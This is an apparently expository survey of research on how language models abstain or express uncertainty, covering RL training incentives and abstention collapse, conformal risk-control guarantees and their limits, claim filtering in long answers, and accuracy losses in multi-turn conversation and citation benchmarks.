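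The model then has little way to recover. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when it answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and almost zero at lower rates. If the model never answers a question, training can't reward it for answering correctly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should raise the answer rate again. Che and colleagues show that this effect is proportional to a(1 − a) × (v − v₀), where v₀ is the original score, so it fades along with the reward signal.

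Experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B tested the theory with a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. The experiments tracked 500 questions that the model could answer with 94–97% accuracy when forced to. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to below 1% in all three runs. The probability stayed at 100% when the reward signal from the harder questions was removed, so those questions caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The mixture was designed to meet the conditions for collapse, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary training.

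The logic puzzles fit this account. Judging by the results of the model trained without a penalty, answering everything would earn slightly more than 0 points per puzzle at λ = 5 but lose about 0.8 at λ = 10 and 2.4 at λ = 20. The λ = 10 model collapsed temporarily, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point before returning to 10%, while the λ = 20 model collapsed and never recovered.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty, λ. Suppose four of five sampled responses are abstentions and the fifth is an answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1 or 9. On questions the model rarely answers, training therefore works as if λ were 1, with a threshold of 50%. The same arithmetic applies if the developer changes the reward for abstaining instead, which may be why the coverage of TruthRL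 models barely moved.

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the extremes to comparing every response with the group's average. When a wrong answer earned 0, a correct one earned 1 and abstaining earned a fixed amount in between, a strong model almost never abstained on mathematics problems. A weaker one abstained on all of them once that amount reached 0.5. The threshold rule prescribes some of this, since a model that usually gets a question right should answer it. Their method, also called UCPO, compares answers only with other answers and adjusts the reward for abstaining as the model improves.

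Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, which earns 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct and 1 − c² if it is wrong. The model earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly. After training, a program applies the threshold. The reward must also include enough points for being correct, or the model can earn more by becoming less accurate. With the confidence score alone, a model that has a 30% chance of being correct and reports 30% averages 0.79, while one that is certainly wrong and reports 0% earns 1. Adding 2 points for each correct answer raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1. In their tests, this training raised both accuracy and coverage, although they read the confidence with a probe instead of asking the model for it. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their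 own method, Reinforced Hesitation, with a model trained to state its confidence in words. Reinforced Hesitation scored higher on mathematics problems whenever errors carried a penalty, so training abstention directly can still be worthwhile if it does not collapse.

### Comparing the two approaches at equal coverage

To separate better answers from better choices about which to withhold, Zhang and colleagues compare each trained model with the model it started from.

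Suppose the original model answers all N questions and gets a share r₀ of them wrong. After training or filtering, the system answers a share c of the questions. Its remaining errors are the original errors, minus those it corrected, plus any right answers it turned into wrong ones, minus the wrong answers it withheld. Dividing by the number of questions answered, cN, gives

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

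G_ans, the answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. If two systems start from the same model and have the same coverage, any difference in their risks comes from G_ans, G_dis or both.

For example, suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 300 answers, of which 240 are wrong. G_dis is 80%, and 160 of the remaining 700 answers are wrong, a risk of 22.9%. A trained model also abstains on 300 questions, including 240 that the original got wrong, but it corrects 60 of the other wrong answers and gets 10 questions wrong that the original got right. Its G_dis is also 80%, but because it answers more of the remaining questions correctly, only 110 of its 700 answers are wrong, a risk of 15.7%.

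TruthRL's advantage was mostly of this kind. Zhang and colleagues compared it with filters on the original models, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without documents to consult. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the distinguishing ability was 59.5% for a filter based on token probability, 74.8% for the judgement of correctness and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL reached 84.3%, no better than the best filter. Its answering ability averaged 5.1 points, while a filter's is zero because it does not change the answers.

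This suggested a simpler recipe, which they call TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first trained each model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then filtered its answers. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations, with both filters set to the coverage of the trained model in that row:

| Abstention training | Risk of the trained model | Probe on the original model | TAPS with a probe |
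|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on a model with no further training. TruthRL did better than that probe, but TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where TAPS was about 5 points better. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse on average. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the overall advantage fell to 0.2 points. TAPS therefore seems roughly equal to TruthRL rather than clearly better, but it also lets the operator change coverage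 without retraining.

Training for accuracy made all the models more accurate, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often made Llama's token probabilities, judgements of correctness and semantic entropy less informative. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training.

The experiments cover only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and short factual questions. Every question had a reference answer, so the experiments do not show how either approach handles unanswerable questions. The probe needs labelled data, and Zhang and colleagues fitted it on questions from the same datasets they used to test it. TruthRL also needs correct answers for training, so the probe's labels are an extra burden mainly for an operator who would otherwise use a finished model unchanged.

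### Where each approach fits

A filter suits an operator who runs the model and handles questions with different stakes, because the operator can set a separate threshold for each kind of question and raise it if errors prove too common. An operator with access to the model's internals and a few thousand graded answers can train a probe, which adds almost nothing to the running cost. An operator who receives only text has to rely on the model's stated confidence or pay for repeated samples. In either case, the filter can run only once the answer is complete, so the system cannot show text to the user as the model writes it.

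Training makes more sense when the developer cannot run a separate filter. A developer who releases a model for people to use on their own phones or computers does not control the software around it, and many of those users will never add a filter. The developer also lacks that control when the model's output goes straight into another company's product. A trained model can also explain what information is missing or ask for it, whereas a simple filter can only replace the answer with a standard message.

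A filter added to a model that already abstains can lower coverage but not raise it, because there is no answer to recover where the model abstained. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on top of TruthRL sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but did worse near TruthRL's coverage on two of the three datasets. A developer who chooses training should measure coverage on questions the original model could answer, since the average reward can keep rising while the model stops answering them.

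## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

An operator usually chooses a filter's threshold by checking past answers, and luck can make a threshold look better than it is. For example, policy C made three errors in 300 answers, but a system with a true error rate of 2.5% would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best record makes the problem worse, because the best record is partly due to luck.

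An operator can use a calibration set to put an upper bound on the error rate. The set consists of questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as future questions and not used to build the system.

### How many answers a low error rate takes

In the simplest case, the operator fixes the threshold in advance and the system answers n independent calibration questions without an error. If the true error rate is r, the probability of an error-free run is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free answers, and certifying 0.1% takes about 3,000.

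Any errors increase the number of answers needed. With one error in n answers, the bound is about 4.7/n, so certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes about 470 answers. With three errors, it takes about 770. Policy C's three errors in 300 answers give a bound of about 2.6%. Abstentions don't count towards n, so a system with 30% coverage needs 1,000 labelled questions to produce 300 answers.

These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for independent right-or-wrong outcomes. Hoeffding's bound is easier to compute. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. It is far looser at low error rates. With δ at 5%, it requires about 15,000 error-free answers to certify an error rate of at most 1%.

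### Testing several thresholds

Suppose an operator tests 20 thresholds that are all too lax, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Tests on the same calibration set are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to test several thresholds while keeping the chance of certifying one that is too lax at or below δ. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying a 1% error rate then takes about 600 error-free answers instead of 300. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, moves to laxer ones and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction because the operator can certify a threshold that is too lax only if the first such threshold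 in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. The operator must choose the order before seeing the calibration results. For a 5% target, the first threshold must also let through at least 59 answers to have a chance of passing.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure that chooses the threshold in one step. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to "I don't know" replies, using agreement among sampled answers as the confidence score. The procedure is as follows:

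1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers, and choose a target risk α.
2. Have the model answer each question, and record the answer's confidence score and whether it is correct.
3. For each threshold t, count the wrong answers that score at least t. Call this number W(t).
4. Choose the lowest t for which (W(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.
5. In use, give every answer that scores at least t and abstain on the rest.

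With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the chosen threshold lets through at most 49 wrong answers. The procedure guarantees that the probability of answering the next question wrongly is at most 5%.

The added 1 counts the next question as an error in advance. This works because, if the operator already knew that question's result, they could choose the lowest threshold that let through wrong answers on at most a share α of all n + 1 questions. The proof requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next question is then as likely as any other to be one of these errors, so its chance of being one is at most α. The real procedure counts that question as an error whatever its result, so its threshold is at least as high. A higher threshold cannot let through more wrong answers, so the guarantee still holds.

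### What the guarantee counts

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

Users who receive an answer care more about selective risk, but the proof doesn't cover it because withholding more answers can raise selective risk, as in the earlier example with five answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their procedure can miss its target by a wide margin when raising the threshold can increase the measured loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding one calibration question barely changes the result.

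*LEC* (2025) instead expresses the limit on selective risk as a limit on an average. It assigns each wrong answer a value of 1 − α, each right answer −α and each abstention 0. If the average value is zero or less, selective risk is at most α.

Conformal risk control's guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. An average of 5% could mean that half of all calibration sets lead to an error rate of 2% and the other half to 8%, and an operator usually has just one set. An inequality given by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues shows that a 5% average leaves up to a 10% chance that the true rate is 50% or more. A high-probability guarantee is stronger, because it limits to δ the chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold gives an error rate above the target. Coverage is lower, though, because the safety margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n, and *LEC*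 criticizes such bounds as often too conservative. Still, the average guarantee gives little assurance to an operator who calibrates once and then runs the system for months.

### A test on seven models

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose CIC, a method that gives a high-probability bound on selective risk. It closely resembles the earlier *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025). For each candidate threshold, CIC counts the calibration answers that pass and the errors among them, then computes a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound. It selects the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

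They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. CIC accepts any confidence estimator, and the paper mentions several, but its tables report only semantic entropy from ten samples. These are some of the results for CommonsenseQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

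| Model | Error rate, no filter | Risk at 5% target | Coverage at 5% target | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Risk at 10% target | Coverage at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.3% | 4.0% | 17.6% | 34 | 9.0% | 62.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 | 7.1% | 13.2% |

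On TriviaQA, six of the models had risks of 3.7% to 4.2% at the 5% target, with coverage between 24% and 72%. For the seventh, Vicuna-7B, a threshold was found in only one of 100 splits. With Hoeffding's bound, no threshold was found in any split for six of the seven models.

Vicuna-13B's risk of 5.5% is above the target, but it comes from only 14 splits. The one threshold found for Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA also gave a risk above the target, at 5.7%. These results don't break the guarantee, because a calibration that returns no threshold does not violate it. When a target is barely achievable, the few calibrations that pass do so partly by luck, so an operator who gets a threshold after several failed attempts has reason to distrust it.

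The theorem assumes that the operator fixes a list of thresholds in advance and applies the Bonferroni correction, but the printed algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and applies no correction. Dong and Shinnou justify omitting the correction as fixed-sequence testing. That method must stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues, so the proof doesn't cover it as written. The average risks in the table don't show whether this matters, because a high-probability guarantee applies to individual splits. Qwen2.5-14B's average risk of 4.4% has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some splits probably exceeded 5%, though part of that variation is chance in the test half.

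### The least a system must withhold

Some abstention is unavoidable whatever the method. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out that if μ is above the target α, the system must abstain on at least this share of questions:

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

A perfect confidence estimator would reach this minimum by withholding only wrong answers. Policy A, with an error rate of 30%, would have to abstain on 26% of questions to lower that rate to 5%. Policy B abstained on 40% to reach 5%, and the extra 14 points are due to imperfect confidence scores.

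A model can abstain on far more questions than its target requires. At the 10% target, Qwen2.5-14B had to abstain on at least 8% of CommonsenseQA and abstained on 13.5%, while Vicuna-13B had to abstain on at least 27% and abstained on 87%. If confidence scores are unrelated to correctness, a model can meet a target below μ only by answering nothing. In Kotte's own tests of open models at targets of up to 20%, the most successful of three bounds certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

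### Learning from users' ratings

Once a system is in use, its operator rarely has the correct answers. Users may rate the answers they see with a thumbs up or down, but they can't rate answers the system withholds. The questions may also change over time. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) addresses both problems with ExAUL, which adjusts the threshold after every question.

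ExAUL keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For each question it draws a threshold at random, with higher-weighted thresholds more likely to be drawn, and gives the answer if the answer's score reaches that threshold. It then assigns a loss of 0 for a correct answer, slightly more than α for an abstention and nearly 1 for a wrong answer, and reduces the weight of thresholds that incur losses. By the threshold rule, answering is the better choice under these losses when the chance of being correct is above roughly 1 − α.

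One rating provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.7 gets a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have allowed that answer, so ExAUL updates all of them. If ExAUL abstains on that answer instead, it updates all the thresholds above 0.7, because they would also have made it abstain.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each question after studying the system's past decisions, as long as the adversary can't see the current one. It applies to the error rate over the whole sequence of questions, which may exceed the target by an allowance that shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T questions. This allowance is large. With 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the formula still permits an error rate about 7.5 percentage points above the target after 30,000 questions, even if the system answers them all. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point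 would take about 1.7 million questions.

The system came much closer to its target in simulation. GPT-5.4 answered questions from a smaller model that played the user, and another copy of the smaller model rated the answers. With a target of 10%, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. Risk was higher at first, so early users had less protection.

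*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) aims for a bound that holds throughout a run. In simulations with a 20% target, a simple tuning method met the target on average but violated it at some point in all ten runs.

### Removing claims from long answers

A long answer often mixes true and false claims, so withholding all of it discards the true ones too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that removes claims until the rest meets a target. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a score, such as the number of times it appears in five other sampled answers. Claims that score below a threshold are removed. To set the threshold, the operator first finds, for each calibration answer, the lowest value at which that threshold and every higher one leave only true claims. With 99 calibration answers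 and a target error rate α of 10%, the final threshold is the 90th smallest of these values. In general, for n calibration answers, its rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A new filtered answer will then contain no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career. Across a set of biographies, removing around half the claims raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth had a similar effect.

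An answer with every claim removed still satisfies the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested claim filtering on models that had reference documents and found that strict targets often left empty or uninformative answers. They therefore also measured factuality among only the non-empty answers. If 90 of 100 answers pass but 30 of those are empty, then 60 of the 70 non-empty answers pass, or 86%. They also tested whether the remaining claims were enough to answer the question. Larger models were not consistently better at scoring claims. A small model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement did about as well as a language model, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

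Later work tries to lose less content. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the threshold to each prompt, so answers on easy topics can lose less than answers on hard ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) keeps the remaining steps of an argument coherent, since a correct step may make no sense without the one before it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes how the system samples whole answers instead of cutting claims out afterwards. It warns that using a language model to repair a filtered answer can introduce new false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies filtering to questions that need several rounds of search, and stricter targets still generally leave fewer claims or none.

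### Changed data

All the guarantees based on a calibration set assume that future questions resemble those in the set. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* warns against quoting a certified bound without stating that assumption. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The system missed its target in 14 of the 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold online helped when the data changed gradually, but not in these transfers. A stricter monitor, which received the correct answer to every question, did not certify any of the 16.

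Changing a model's settings after calibration can invalidate the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) demonstrated this in tests of eight small models, varying temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. An operator who compresses a model to cut costs therefore needs to calibrate again. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they calibrated a claim filter on GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's. Factuality also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty.

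A system can defer questions that look unlike those in the calibration set. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a method for translating instructions into formal logic, does this by measuring how far a new instruction is from known examples. The paper acknowledges that no procedure based on a finite sample can detect every changed input.

### Unequal groups and wrong labels

A system can meet its target error rate overall but exceed it for one group of users. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions and set a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was about 5–7% on TriviaQA and 16–21% on Natural Questions. When Natural Questions made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-5.4 met the target with an overall rate of 7.0%, despite making errors far more often on the harder questions. When they made up four fifths, its overall rate was 13.8%, above the target.

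Separate thresholds would address this if the operator could identify the groups, but each group would need its own calibration data. With ten groups and a 1% limit, the operator would need about 3,000 error-free answers instead of 300. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group an input belongs to. In a hallucination detection test, this method's results varied less than the standard method's as the mixture of groups changed.

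The guarantees also depend on the labels. If a grader misses a third of the wrong answers, a system with a measured error rate of 5% has a true error rate of 7.5%, and a larger calibration set won't correct this. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data after finding extensive errors in earlier crowdsourced labels. In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, the model that supplied feedback agreed with people on 91.69% of a sample of answers to Natural Questions, so the disagreement of about 8% is almost as large as their usual 10% target.

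Different grading rules can produce very different error rates. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accepted an answer if an automatic measure scored its similarity to the reference at 0.6 or higher, and found error rates of 9–16% for three Qwen2.5 models. Kotte required an exact match and found an average error rate of 44% for five models, including the same three. The other two models and differences in prompts may explain some of the gap. But exact matching can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently, while a similarity score can accept an answer that resembles the reference but has the wrong name or date. An error rate certified at 5% under one rule could therefore be far from 5% under the other.

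## Dialogue: early answers and long answers

A certified error rate applies to answers to single questions. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return her headphones but doesn't mention that she has opened them. The chatbot assumes they are unopened and promises a refund. When she later mentions the opened box, the promise is still in the context and can influence the new reply.

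Long answers carry a separate risk, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 67% (0.98^20). With 35 claims, it is below one half. For 90% of 20-claim answers to be free of errors, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true. Real errors often cluster, since one misreading can make several claims false. With claims 98% likely to be true, 20-claim answers would still average 0.4 false claims, but more answers would have no errors and the rest would have more errors each.

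### An instruction spread over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a user gives the details of a task gradually. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named it an outstanding paper.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" splits complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and reveals them over several messages. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages mention the snowball fight, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. Before the last message, a model might divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, which leaves a net gain of 12, so the correct answer is five hours.

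GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The researchers did not tell the tested model that details would arrive later, and did not encourage it to ask for them. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. This rule is lenient because a model that guesses after every message gets several attempts.

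The experiment used 600 instructions, 15 models and six tasks. Each model received every instruction in three forms: the original, a single message listing the pieces as bullet points, and the pieces one at a time. With ten runs of each, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
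|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The first four rows give the percentage of correct results. Captions are scored on similarity to a reference, and summaries on coverage and accurate citations.

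Spreading out the instruction lowered scores by an average of 39% across all models and tasks. Scores on the bulleted version were 95% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones, and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

A smaller experiment split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces. In translation, neither model's score fell noticeably when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, since a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones. The loss seems to arise in tasks where a late detail changes the whole answer, as in the problem about melting snowballs.

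The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later repeated the six tasks with newer models. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python. Laban expects real conversations to go worse, because the simulated users never change their minds. The simulated users also eventually supply every detail, which real users may not do.

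### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and divided the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the result of a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. When the pieces arrived separately, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs averaged about 50 points.

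On tasks with only right and wrong answers, aptitude can stay high while the success rate falls sharply. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete instruction, but in only three of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, while its success rate falls from 100% to 30%. High aptitude therefore means only that the model can still produce a correct answer in some runs, which is useful to someone willing to start again several times. A user who has one conversation and cannot check the answer can expect only the average success rate, which is 30% in this example.

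Making sampling less random does not solve the problem. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on the original instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instructions came in pieces over several messages, it was still about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature at zero. Some variation remains in practice at temperature zero, and one different word in an early message can change everything that follows.

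### Why models do not recover

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to four behaviors. Models attempt a full answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on that attempt when new details arrive, so their answers grow longer as they revise them. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and neglect those in between. They also write long replies, which introduce assumptions that they can later mistake for the user's requirements.

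Repeating the user's details helps, but only partly. The researchers tried restating everything in one extra message at the end, and also restating all earlier details in each new message. These are average scores on the Python, database, tool and mathematics tasks:

| Form of the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
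| Several messages, with earlier details repeated in each | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Several messages, then a complete restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The first and last rows make the most informative comparison. In both, the final message to the model contains every detail, but in the last row that message follows an earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that history, even though it had an extra attempt. Missing information can't explain this difference. The model's own early answers probably account for much of it, although the experiment did not test this directly by removing those answers while keeping the user's messages.

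*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the loss to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not to a lack of capability. This explanation fits the early turns, when no model could know about the melting, but it fits the 14 points less well because the user has stated the whole request by then.

Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into a new conversation. Users should read the summary first, because the model may have added one of its own assumptions.

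### Training a model to wait

A developer can also train the model to wait until it has the details before answering. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing to early answers in conversation. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct attempts, which encourages the model to guess early. The paper's method, RLAAR, also rewards abstaining.

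During training, the model takes part in whole simulated conversations, with its own replies left in the context. In most of them, the user eventually supplies every detail needed, and a correct final answer earns 1. In a tenth of them, by default, the conversation ends before the user has supplied them all, and the model earns 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Every other outcome earns 0. Whenever a detail is missing, the model cannot determine whether another message will come, so the reward encourages it to wait.

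Long conversations are hard to learn from at first, because a weak model rarely reaches a correct answer in them and so rarely receives a reward. Li and colleagues therefore use a curriculum that begins with complete problems, which set a baseline for the average reward. Training then moves to problems split into two pieces, and adds another piece each time the average reward reaches 80% of the baseline. Once the model has passed five pieces, the number of pieces varies at random.

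They trained three small models on mathematics and programming problems. When problems were split across several messages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 82.2% on mathematics and from 46.1% to 63.2% on database queries, which were not in the training data. Its accuracy hardly changed when each problem came in a single message, so the model had become better at handling the conversation and not just at the tasks. Averaged over four tasks, its accuracy on split problems was 62.6% of its single-message accuracy before training and 75.1% afterwards.

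They also withheld details in testing and counted how often the model indicated that it could not yet solve the problem. Qwen3-8B did so 33.5% of the time before training and 73.4% afterwards. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, did so 33.5% of the time. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the figure to 49.0%, but the share of accuracy it kept was almost unchanged, at 62.7%.

The proportion of incomplete conversations in training has to be small. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

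| Incomplete conversations in training | One-message accuracy kept | Abstained when details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When rewarded only for accuracy, the model abstained less than it had before training, which is consistent with the incentive argument. It abstained too readily and lost most of its ability to finish a task when half the conversations were incomplete. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so too much reward for abstaining pushes the model to abstain everywhere. Che and colleagues produced a similar collapse with single questions.

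The curriculum also mattered. Without it, the same model kept 63.2% of its accuracy and abstained on 57.8% of incomplete problems. Letting the model advance at 60% of the baseline instead of 80% was worse than using no curriculum, and accuracy (40.9%) was even lower than with no training.

The word "Abstain" alone receives full reward, but a reply that names the missing detail and asks for it receives none unless it also includes that word. This is awkward for anyone building an assistant, because the model learns when to wait but gets no reward for helping the user move on.

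### Sources that do not support the claims

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems together, with long answers over several turns. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, making three turns. Every message asks the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

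The researchers sampled 100 conversations each from law, research and medicine, and took up to five claims from every answer. An automated judge searched the web for each cited source and read its full text where it could, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, its details are wrong, or it doesn't support the claim. In one example, the model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time, so checking only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

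Programming answers rarely cite anything, so there the judge looked for packages and functions that do not exist and failed the whole answer if it found one. These are the failure rates, with the three turns combined:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
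| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a great deal on research and medicine, but GPT-5.2's rate on law and Opus 4.5's rate on programming were slightly higher with it, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance. These models are about a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to what current products do.

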